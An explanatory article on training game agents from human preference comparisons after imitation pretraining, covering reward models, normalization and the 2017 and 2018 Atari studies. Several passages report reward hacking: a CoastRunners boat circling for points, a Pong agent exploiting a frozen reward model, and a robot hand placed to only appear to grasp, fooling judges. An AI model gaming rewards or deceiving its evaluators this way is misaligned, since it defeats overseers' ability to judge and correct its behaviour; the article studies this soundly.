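# Reward models from human preferences for game agents pretrained by imitation

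## How a game agent is trained from human comparisons

A game agent is a program that plays a video game. It receives the screen image about ten times a second and responds with button presses and joystick movements. Researchers can train such an agent by having people watch two stretches of play and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many of these choices to score any stretch of play, and the agent then practises to raise the scores its play receives from the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the game's own score. Later studies first trained the agent to copy recorded human players, so the comparisons only had to adjust the play of an agent that was already passable.

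### Copying human players

The part of the agent that chooses actions is its policy: a neural network that takes recent screen images and returns a probability for each possible action. Imitation pretraining, or behavior cloning, fits this network to recordings of people playing. For every recorded moment the network receives the images the player saw, and the training program computes a loss,

$$-\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots)$$

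where $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ the image at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action the player took. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training lowers the average loss over all the recordings. No reward enters anywhere, and the recordings can come from many games at once: *NitroGen* (2026) describes a training set of 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.

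The loss is low when the agent acts like the recorded players, even if they played badly. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent trained on everyone's games therefore also picks up the habits of novices and malicious players. Filtering helps a little. The recordings for *Lumine* (2025), an agent for open-world games, came to 1,731 hours after rules removed most idle actions and shaky camera work, but such rules do not catch a player who is wandering aimlessly or playing badly. People also react to an image a fraction of a second late, so the recording pairs each action with a later image than the one that prompted it. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto and Pussinen, 2020) demonstrated this mismatch.

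Even when the recordings are flawless, an agent trained by imitation reproduces the differences between good players. Suppose 60% of players take the left path out of a base and 40% take the right. The imitation loss is lowest when the policy goes left 60% of the time, so a designer who wants a teammate that always goes left cannot get one by training on more of the same data. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) note in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that imitation cannot take an agent much beyond the person it copies, and that this person must be able to do the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise a good result.

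### Why the reward is hard to write

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to improve an agent beyond what imitation achieves. The agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more probable. In a commercial game, supplying the reward means instrumenting the software to extract a score or a win, which, according to *Pixels to Play* (2025), typically ties the work to a single game.

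A game's score may be the wrong measure to train an agent on. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, catching fire and crashing into other boats. Its score was about 20% above that of human players.

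For many goals, nobody has a numerical score to use as a reward. The *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the organisers of this Minecraft contest picked tasks such as making a waterfall and building a village house because a program cannot easily check them. A person could watch the agent and reward it directly, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of play. With a reward model, people judge a small sample of that play and the model scores the rest.

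### The training loop

One round of training has four steps.

1. The agent plays, and the program stores its trajectories (whole episodes of observations and actions).
2. The program takes pairs of trajectories, or of short clips cut from them, and shows them to a person. The person prefers one, declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. Each recorded judgment is one comparison.
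3. The program fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. The agent plays on, with the reward model supplying the reward, and reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to raise the predicted reward.

The round then starts again with fresh play. Comparisons of the agent's current behavior, gathered in this way, are called online feedback. An experimenter can also stop after the first pass through step 3 and train the agent against a frozen reward model, one that receives no new comparisons. This takes less human time but is riskier, for reasons explained below.

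Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently. But each comparison carries little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that comparisons provide a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Much of that can be wasted at the start, when an untrained agent presses buttons at random and a judge has little basis for preferring one clip to another. They therefore pretrained the agent by imitation, since an agent that already plays somewhat like a person reaches more of the game and produces clips worth comparing.

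### From comparisons to a score

The reward model, written $\hat r$, gives a number to each step of play. In the Atari studies the score of a clip is the sum of these numbers, $R = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$; Jelley and colleagues have the network output a single number for a whole trajectory. Either way, training needs a link between two scores and a person's choice. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests:

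$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Here $P(1 \succ 2)$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1. If the rewards sum to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, this probability is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / 10.11$, or about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

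Fitting means adjusting the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, added up over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The labels $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the person chose clip 1, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if they chose clip 2. The slope of the loss with respect to $R_1$ is $P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_1$, which is −0.27 in the first case and +0.73 in the second. Training therefore raises $R_1$ slightly in the first case and lowers it by more in the second, because the model had assigned that choice a lower probability.

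People don't mark which moment in a clip made them prefer it. The network must infer this from what many preferred clips have in common, and with few comparisons it can learn the wrong feature.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. The formula doesn't account for this, because its probability $P$ approaches 1 as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The prediction becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which turns 0.73 into 0.71 and never rises above 0.95. This prevents one mistaken answer on an obvious pair from dominating the fit.

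### Why the scores need normalizing

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so the comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) sets out this property formally.

Multiplying both scores by ten, to give 20 and 10, keeps the clips in the same order but raises the predicted probability to 0.99995. The only difference is that the judge is now predicted to choose more consistently. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the reward by a "temperature" that represents the noise in people's choices. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged. The plain formula sets the temperature to 1 by convention, so a large gap between fitted scores may mean only that judges agreed about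 the pair.

When the labels are perfectly consistent, the scores can grow without limit. If one clip wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting score is infinite. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes this for a player who has never lost. Jelley and colleagues used labels from a rule that made no mistakes, and they had to add a penalty on large values to keep the scores of the best and worst trajectories from becoming too extreme.

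Reinforcement learning, unlike the comparisons, is sensitive to the scale of the reward. Larger rewards produce larger changes to the policy and count for more against other training terms, such as a bonus for trying varied actions. Experimenters therefore rescale the reward model's output before the agent uses it. Both Atari studies shifted it to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Ibarz and colleagues, who repeated this every 100,000 steps, found the value by trial. Jelley and colleagues mapped the lowest score among their training trajectories to 0 and the highest to 1, and they describe the step as crucial and often overlooked. Because the scales differ, predicted rewards can't be compared directly across studies.

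### Overoptimization

The true score is the measure the experimenter cares about, such as game points or the share of episodes in which the agent succeeds. The agent does not see it in training. Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true score stalls or falls. Many papers call this reward hacking, a term that also covers hand-written rewards such as the CoastRunners score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" more narrowly, only for the range in which true reward strictly falls as predicted reward rises.

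*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects overoptimization with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the mechanism is statistical. Suppose the predicted score equals the true score plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then a trajectory predicted to be 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above it, because selecting high predictions also favors positive errors. This effect alone makes true gains smaller than predicted but does not reverse them. A reversal requires larger errors, which typically occur when the agent plays in ways unlike anything in the comparisons. The reward model's predictions are unreliable there, and some are far too high. Reinforcement learning searches for high predicted reward, so it tends to find those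 errors.

An agent can learn to exploit errors in a frozen reward model. With online feedback, people continue to judge the agent's play during training, so they soon see a new exploit and mark it down. Another common safeguard is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. After imitation pretraining, this penalty keeps the agent close to humanlike play.

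### Simulated preferences

In many of these experiments, a program labels the clips instead of a person, using a rule or the game's own score. It adds up the true reward in each of two clips and marks the one with the larger total as preferred. These labels are called simulated or synthetic preferences, and the rule that produces them is called an oracle or a scripted teacher.

Games suit this research because they often have a true score that the experimenter can hide. The Atari studies blacked out the score on the screen, trained the agent on the reward model's output instead of the game's points, and then checked how many points it had won. In a task without a score, experimenters can only judge the agent by watching it. They can also use the hidden score to answer thousands of queries instantly and for free, which lets them repeat a run many times and vary one setting at a time.

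When preferences are simulated, the same score produces the labels and evaluates the agent. Success then shows that the procedure can recover a known score from comparisons, but not whether people's judgments would have conveyed the goal, which is the reason for asking people. Ibarz and colleagues list the ways such experiments can fail. With simulated preferences, the reward model may fit the labels badly, or the agent may fail to raise the predicted reward. With human labels, people may also make labeling mistakes or want something different from what the score counts.

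The rule also differs from a human judge. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers with more human failings: some flip 10% of their answers, some give more weight to the end of a clip, and some skip pairs in which nothing good happens. On simulated robot tasks, wrong answers often seriously hurt the performance of methods that worked well with perfect labels. Human judgments can also be more helpful than the rule. When neither clip earns a point, the rule produces a tie, but a person may prefer the clip in which the agent was making progress.

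How much rule-made labels overstate a method's performance seems to depend on the task. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), again on simulated robots, the average score was 78.6 with rule-made labels and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking task the scores were 108.1 and 90.8. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), by contrast, reports a method that did markedly worse with rule-made labels than with human ones, and warns against treating the two kinds as interchangeable.

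### The parallel with language models

Jelley and colleagues train their game agent in much the same order as chat assistants, and take the procedure directly from them. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, while the game agent learns to predict the next action in recorded play. Each is then fine-tuned on a smaller, better-chosen set of examples, the language model on written instructions and answers and the agent on selected recordings. People then compare several answers to one prompt, or several trajectories from one starting point. A copy of the trained network, with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, becomes the reward model, and reinforcement learning raises the predicted reward. Before reinforcement learning, Jelley and colleagues add a stage called preference fine-tuning, in which the agent imitates those of its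 own trajectories that the reward model scores highest. This saves playing time, which is useful because a modern console game often has to run at normal speed, making play slower than generating text.

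## Atari experiments with comparisons alone

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games without imitation pretraining. Each agent started as a randomly initialized network and learned its goal only from comparisons. Researchers had trained agents from preferences before, but mostly on small problems where a programmer had already chosen the relevant features. In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) credit this study and its 2018 successor with extending the idea to deep networks, which in this study took raw screen images as input.

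For each game, the study compares training on human comparisons, training on simulated preferences computed from the hidden score, and training on the score itself.

### What the judges did

The human judges were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each game. They first had to play it for five minutes, because a short clip of an unfamiliar game is hard to interpret. They then watched pairs of clips, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and picked the one in which better things happened.

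The instructions told annotators to judge only what they could see in the clip and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. A clip that began after the agent had died counted as average play, while one that showed the death was definitely bad. These rules suited the reward model, which received only four consecutive frames at a time and could not have learned from judgments based on earlier play.

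Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so the 5,500 comparisons for one game took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this labor cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the day of computing that one agent needed. They argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would therefore save little.

They also removed hints that could have revealed the agent's goal. They blacked out the score, the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game, and the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider, a shooting game. The agent received no signal when it lost a life or a game ended, since an agent can learn much about a task from what ends it. In every game except Pong, the rule that produced the simulated preferences subtracted a penalty at those moments, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons.

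### When to ask, and about which clips

The first 500 comparisons covered clips of random play. The program fitted the reward model to these before reinforcement learning began, to reduce the risk that an untrained reward model would teach the agent bad habits it could not unlearn. The remaining 5,000 came in during training, at a rate that fell to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and about a tenth after 45 million. Contractors worked uneven hours, so the human runs followed this schedule only roughly. The reward model trained on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave weight to the agent's recent play.

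The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The agent's reward was the average of their normalized outputs. To select pairs of clips for the judge to compare, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each network to predict which clip the judge would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

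Suppose the three networks give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning. The variance of these predictions is 0.107, which puts the pair high on the list. If all three give it a 0.5 chance, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, even though each network rates the two clips as equally likely to win. The method favors pairs that the networks disagree about, on the theory that they disagree where they have seen too few comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a simple substitute for the ideal, which is to request the comparison with the highest expected information gain.

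### Results by game

With simulated preferences, the agents learned something in most of the games, but how closely their performance matched that of an agent trained on the real score varied widely.

| Game | What the contractors were to prefer | Simulated preferences against training on the score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Hitting enemy ships without being hit | Equal or close with 3,300 comparisons |
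| Pong | Getting the ball past the opponent, not missing it | Equal or close with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, collecting divers, keeping enough air | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | Recoloring blocks without falling off or meeting enemies | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders | Hitting enemy ships without being hit | Never equal, though the agent often cleared the first level |
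| Breakout | Returning the ball and breaking blocks | Never equal; a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
| Enduro | Passing cars without being passed | Poor, because the learning algorithm also struggled with the real score |

In most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human comparisons gave about the same results as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the shortfall: mistakes, differences in judgment between contractors on the same run, and uneven working hours, which could concentrate the comparisons in a few narrow stretches of the agent's development.

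Human labels failed most clearly in Q*bert, where the agent never learned to beat the first level. The authors suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to watch. Simulated preferences avoid this problem because a rule generates them by adding up the points in each clip. With these preferences, the same method performed nearly as well as training on the score, so an experiment that used only simulated preferences would have missed the failure.

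In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's summary of the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the method "failed to work at all" in Q*bert and Breakout. This is hard to reconcile with the Breakout scores of 20 and 50 from simulated preferences, unless they meant the run with human labels.

In Enduro, however, the agent trained on human comparisons outscored the agent trained on the game's own points. An agent that steers at random almost never overtakes a car, so it rarely earns a point to learn from. The contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, which let the agent learn gradually. Leike and colleagues call the result superhuman. But DQN, a different learning algorithm, reached comparable results from the score alone, so the result does not show that human judgment was a better goal than the score. The human labels made up for a weakness in A2C, the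 policy-gradient method that Christiano and colleagues had chosen.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the others average three. Reinforcement learning results can vary widely when only the random starting values change. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer who rebuilt the system over eight months describes a toy task of moving a dot to the center of a square. When he reran a setup that had already worked, it succeeded in one of three attempts. The small gaps between human and simulated labels are therefore weak evidence, and even the Q*bert failure could partly be bad luck. The algorithm also affects the scores, which differed significantly when Ibarz and colleagues later reran the setup with DQN.

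### Driving level with other cars

Christiano and colleagues also trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, a goal the game doesn't reward. An empty road was also acceptable. Training took about 1,300 human comparisons and 4 million frames of play, compared with 50 million steps in the main experiments. The agent learned to stay almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted its behavior.

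The authors supplied the comparisons for this run themselves, so the result is not evidence that contractors could have conveyed the goal. They judged success by watching the agent and published a video.

The programmer who rebuilt the system got the same behavior from human comparisons. According to the notes to the code, *learning from human preferences*, the process took about two and a half hours: an hour for the first 500 comparisons, half an hour to fit the reward model, and an hour of training with further comparisons. The run used a shortened version of Enduro in which the weather never changes, which avoided the background problem without solving it. According to the notes, the reward model may also have simply memorized which positions were good instead of learning something more general, because by the end the judge's comparisons had covered nearly every position a car can take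 on the track.

When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, a Pong agent learned to exploit the reward model, as a later section describes. Gathering comparisons during training doesn't help, however, if the agent's behavior also fools the judge, because the judge's approval then trains the reward model to give that behavior a high reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

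### Does it help to choose the questions?

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time, a procedure called ablation. The Atari ablations all used simulated preferences, about 5,500 per run. In one, the program picked pairs at random instead of by disagreement. The researchers report that choosing by disagreement worsened performance in some tasks, and they call their measure of uncertainty crude.

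Later work on Atari gives no reason to prefer choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ensemble did no better than random choice and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. The programmer who rebuilt the system had more success with random pairs in early trials. A possible reason, given in the notes to the code, is that the pairs the networks disagree on may mostly show unusual play, which leaves too few questions about ordinary play.

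*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism. Choosing questions by disagreement about rewards can lead to questions about situations that a good agent would never enter, and answering those questions does not improve its play. OPRIDE trains several networks to predict total future reward and selects for comparison the pairs of trajectories on which these predictions conflict most, in order to learn which policy is best even if parts of the reward remain uncertain.

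Outside Atari, the evidence is more favorable to choosing by disagreement. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this approach because it reliably produced the best policies among the options that Lee and colleagues had compared using simulated teachers.

The number of candidate pairs may explain some of the conflict. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) includes a maze task for which six people each labeled 100 pairs. When the program picked 15 pairs from one person's 100, choosing at random worked slightly better than choosing by disagreement. Disagreement worked slightly better when all 600 pairs were pooled, and consistently better on the full dataset, which had vastly more pairs. Christiano and colleagues chose from ten candidates for every pair they showed, which is closer to the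 small pool. But the maze differs from Atari in many other ways, and none of these studies varied the pool size on an Atari game.

### Clip length and the form of the answer

Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips saved the judges little time, because they needed a moment to understand what was happening in a clip of any length. Above a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that range and so used clips of one to two seconds.

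They also tried single frames instead of clips, but only on simulated robots. Single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same result. In the Atari games, they noticed that longer clips were often easier to compare because of the added context. The trouble with Q*bert suggests that 1.7 seconds was too short for at least one game, though they reported no Q*bert run with longer clips.

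Another ablation trained the network on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, the results differed from game to game, and neither method was consistently better. The Atari rewards had already been reduced to little more than plus, minus or zero, which removed the problem of scale. The main reason to use comparisons for these games is therefore that people are more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

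### The effect of starting from random play

The agents had no recordings to copy and no access to the score, so they learned about their goal only from the comparisons. The study therefore tested whether comparisons alone can replace a score, and in some games they could. Without recordings, the agents also used many of the comparisons to learn basics, such as returning a ball, that an agent trained on recorded human play would already know.

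The results don't carry over directly to a pretrained agent. Two clips of competent play may differ only in style or choice of route, which a judge could easily miss in 1.7 seconds. An error in the reward model also does little harm when an agent is pressing buttons at random, but it can destroy skills already learned by imitation. Christiano and colleagues had no pretrained agent, so they couldn't test either possibility.

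## Atari experiments that start from human demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues added a pretraining stage, which the 2017 study lacked. Their agent first learned to imitate recordings of a skilled player, then improved its play through comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as extending the earlier one by using demonstrations both to pretrain the agent and to add comparisons to the reward model's training data.

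The researchers tested the method on nine games. Six came from the 2017 study: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. They left out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent must explore for a long time before it earns many points. Most experiments used simulated preferences computed from the hidden game score and were run three times. Contractors supplied human comparisons for only one version of the method, and each game had only one such run with the full number of labels.

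### Recordings and training protocol

The recordings came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), which used the true score as the reward. An expert game tester had played three to nine episodes of each of the nine games, or about 12 minutes of play for Breakout and 84 minutes for Q*bert. This is far less than the thousands of hours used to train recent imitation agents.

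Training then went through five stages.

1. The agent trains on the recordings alone, for 20,000 small batches of data.
2. The agent plays, and the program cuts pairs of 1.7-second clips from this play at random. The judge compares 500 pairs.
3. The program fits the reward model to these 500 comparisons.
4. The agent trains on the recordings again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model. In the first stage the reward model was still untrained and returned small random values, so the agent could learn only from the player's actions.
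5. The agent, the judge and the reward model go through 500 rounds. In each round the agent plays 100,000 steps, the judge compares new pairs of clips from that play, and the program updates the reward model. The rounds add up to 50 million steps.

The full schedule consisted of 6,800 comparisons, including the first 500. The number of new comparisons per round fell from about 50 at the start of training to about 5 at the end. Ibarz and colleagues also ran schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many comparisons at every stage, for totals of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133.

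Simulated comparisons arrived after every round, but the contractors labeled clips only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so the reward model trained on human labels lagged further behind the agent's current behavior. This labeling pace implies that a full run took about ten days.

The reward model had the same basic design as in the 2017 study, but it was a single network instead of an ensemble, and it trained on all the comparisons collected so far instead of the latest 3,000. Because such a network can easily memorize a few thousand pairs, the researchers held back about 37% of them for testing. They strengthened the network's regularization when its predictions became much worse on the held-out pairs than on the training pairs.

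### Imitation throughout training

The agent is a version of DQN. Its network estimates a value $Q(o, a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $o$, which is the total future reward after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. It does not output action probabilities, so the imitation loss described in the first section does not apply to it.

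To make such an agent imitate, Hester and colleagues added a loss taken from a 2014 paper by Piot, Geist and Pietquin. They named the resulting algorithm DQfD, for deep Q-learning from demonstrations. For each recorded moment, the program computes

$$J_E = \max_a \left[\, Q(o, a) + m(a) \,\right] - Q(o, a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the action the player took. The margin $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and, in the version that Ibarz and colleagues used, 1 for every other action. Suppose the player jumped, and the network values jumping at 2.0 and its best alternative, moving left, at 1.5. The loss is 2.5 − 2.0, or 0.5. It reaches zero only when jumping is worth at least 1 more than every alternative.

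Hester and colleagues explain that ordinary value learning is not enough on its own because the recordings show only what followed the player's actions. The network can therefore give an untried action any value, including a very high one. Value learning updates each estimate using the highest value among the actions available in the next situation, so one such error can spread to many earlier situations. The margin loss keeps the values of untried actions below the value of the player's action.

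Training keeps using this loss after pretraining. The program keeps the recordings permanently in the replay buffer and samples them more often than the agent's own play of equal priority. Each update therefore trains the agent to raise the predicted reward and, in recorded situations, to rank the player's action first. The effect resembles that of a KL penalty, except that it applies only to situations in the recordings.

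Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro, where the human demonstrator was weak, and fell in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the demonstrations. Pretraining was also sensitive to small differences between the demonstration images and the agent's own. Scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations when the researchers blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the two sets of images.

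The replay buffer doesn't store rewards, so the program computes them with the latest reward model each time it draws a batch of past play. A correction from the judge therefore changes how the agent learns from old experience as well as from new play.

### Automatic comparisons from the recordings

One version of the method also used the recorded demonstrations to create comparisons. The program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations, and labeled the demonstration clip as the better one. This added 1,000 comparisons that no one had to judge.

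The rule labels any 1.7-second clip of the expert's play as better than any 1.7-second clip of the pretrained agent's. Some of these labels will be wrong, but on average they train the reward model to give high scores to places that the expert reached and the agent did not. The automatic comparisons improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, made little difference in most other games, and lowered scores in Breakout. Good Breakout players open a hole in the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, but the demonstrations never show this.

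### Scores on the nine games

The table shows average game scores. Both preference columns use 6,800 simulated comparisons, and the column that combines preferences with demonstrations also includes the automatic comparisons. The scores for imitation alone and for training on the true score come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings.

| Game | Recorded player | Imitation alone | Preferences alone | Demonstrations and preferences | DQfD with the true score |
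|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | Extra labels did not help | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
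| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained only by imitation played badly in almost every game. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the imitating agent lost nearly every point. Hester and colleagues report that in most games the network could not fully predict the player's actions even on the recordings it had trained on. They suggest that people may use information that the agent doesn't receive. The pretrained agents in this study were therefore mostly weak players, although their training data included situations that a good player reaches.

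Ibarz and colleagues give three different counts of the games in which preferences improved on imitation. They claim seven in the abstract. In the results, they report improvement in every game but Private Eye, which makes eight, and add that six games improved in every condition. In the discussion, they tie the count of seven to "about 1000 comparisons", which matches the smallest schedule of 1,133. The counts are consistent if eight games improved with enough comparisons, seven of them with only 1,133, and six in every condition. With automatic comparisons, even Private Eye reached a score of 52,000, which is above the imitation score that Hester and colleagues measured.

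The researchers claim superhuman play only for Pong and Enduro. The human demonstrator was poor at both and never won a game of Pong.

The effect of more comparisons varied by game. With demonstrations, scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert rose as the number of comparisons grew. Pong needed very few simulated comparisons in any version. Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend, and Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered the trick of playing behind the wall. Without demonstrations, BeamRider scores peaked at a small number of comparisons and fell with more.

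To compare schedules across games, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled each game's scores so that random play counted as 0 and the best result from any version as 1. On this scale, agents trained with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 simulated comparisons scored higher on their worst game than the median score of agents trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them.

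### Where demonstrations were decisive

An agent that presses buttons at random almost never scores in Montezuma's Revenge, so the simulated judge usually labels pairs of clips as ties. From ties, the reward model can learn only that all the clips are equally good. Private Eye has the same problem. Without human demonstrations, the agent made no progress in either game, however many comparisons it received.

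Agents trained on the true score have this difficulty too. When Hester and colleagues trained an agent on the true score without demonstrations, it averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye. With demonstrations, it averaged 4,638 and 42,457. In Hero, demonstrations raised the score from about 22,000 to 106,000. In these games, demonstrations help mainly by leading the agent to places where it can score.

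In Q*bert, by contrast, an agent can find points without demonstrations. Training on the true score gave a score of 20,694 without demonstrations and 21,793 with them. Demonstrations helped much more when the reward was learned from comparisons, where 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 without. One explanation is that the pretrained agent produced clips that were more useful to compare.

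The choice of learning algorithm complicates that explanation. In Q*bert, Christiano and colleagues' 2017 agent scored 13,000 points with 5,500 simulated comparisons and no demonstrations, close to the 14,000 that Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 agent scored with demonstrations. The 2017 agent used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, while the 2018 agent used DQN. Demonstrations may have made up for a weakness of DQN when it learns from predicted rewards.

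The older method also did better in BeamRider, with 10,000 points against 4,100, and in Seaquest, with 1,200 against 500. Of the six games in both studies, only Q*bert has a higher tabulated score with demonstrations than the best score from either algorithm without them. This study's evidence for pretraining therefore comes mainly from Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games chosen because they are hard to explore.

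Private Eye also shows that a reward model can destroy skills learned by imitation. Imitation alone worked unusually well in this game, slightly better than training on the true score. Adding a reward model fitted only to comparisons of the agent's own clips made performance much worse. Most of those comparisons were ties, so the reward model had little information about what made the imitated behavior good. The drop disappeared when the program added automatically generated comparisons that favored the recorded demonstrations.

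In Enduro, the agent reached 1,600 points without demonstrations but only 1,200 with them, because the imitation loss kept favoring the recorded player's actions after the agent had surpassed that player, who averaged 641 points and never exceeded 803. Hester and colleagues had seen a similar effect when training on the true score, with demonstrations lowering the Enduro result from 2,200 to 1,930.

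### How close the reward model came to the true score

The last two columns of the table show scores for an agent that learned from comparisons, through a reward model, and for one that received the game's points directly. The first agent did better in Pong and Private Eye. It reached about 80% of the other agent's score in BeamRider, between 60% and 65% in Montezuma's Revenge, Q*bert and Enduro, about a third in Hero, just over a quarter in Breakout and 4% in Seaquest.

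Ibarz and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. The simulated judge provides information about the true score only for the clips it compares. The 6,800 pairs contain at most 340,000 steps of play, less than 1% of the 50 million steps in training. They argue that a fair test would give DQfD its reward on only 1% of steps, and state, without reporting figures, that it would then perform very poorly. But that test would put DQfD at a disadvantage, since it has no reward model to estimate the reward on the other 99%. The table also favors DQfD because its scores are averages over the best stretch of three million steps in each run.

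The Seaquest result had a more specific cause, which was that the agent never learned to surface. A player must bring the submarine up for air, and earns a large bonus for surfacing with a full load of divers. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and substituted a penalty, which was smaller than the points it could earn by shooting enemies until the air ran out. The comparisons did not correct this, because they record which clip is better but not by how much. A judge gives the same answer whether the two clips earn 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if other comparisons happen to include rewards in between.

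A poor fit to the comparisons did not always prevent good play. In Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, the highest ratio of any game. Points accumulate continuously with speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the simulated judge picks the one with the higher score. The reward model failed to predict many of these choices but did learn to penalize crashes. Its predicted rewards followed the game score closely over long stretches, and the agent drove well.

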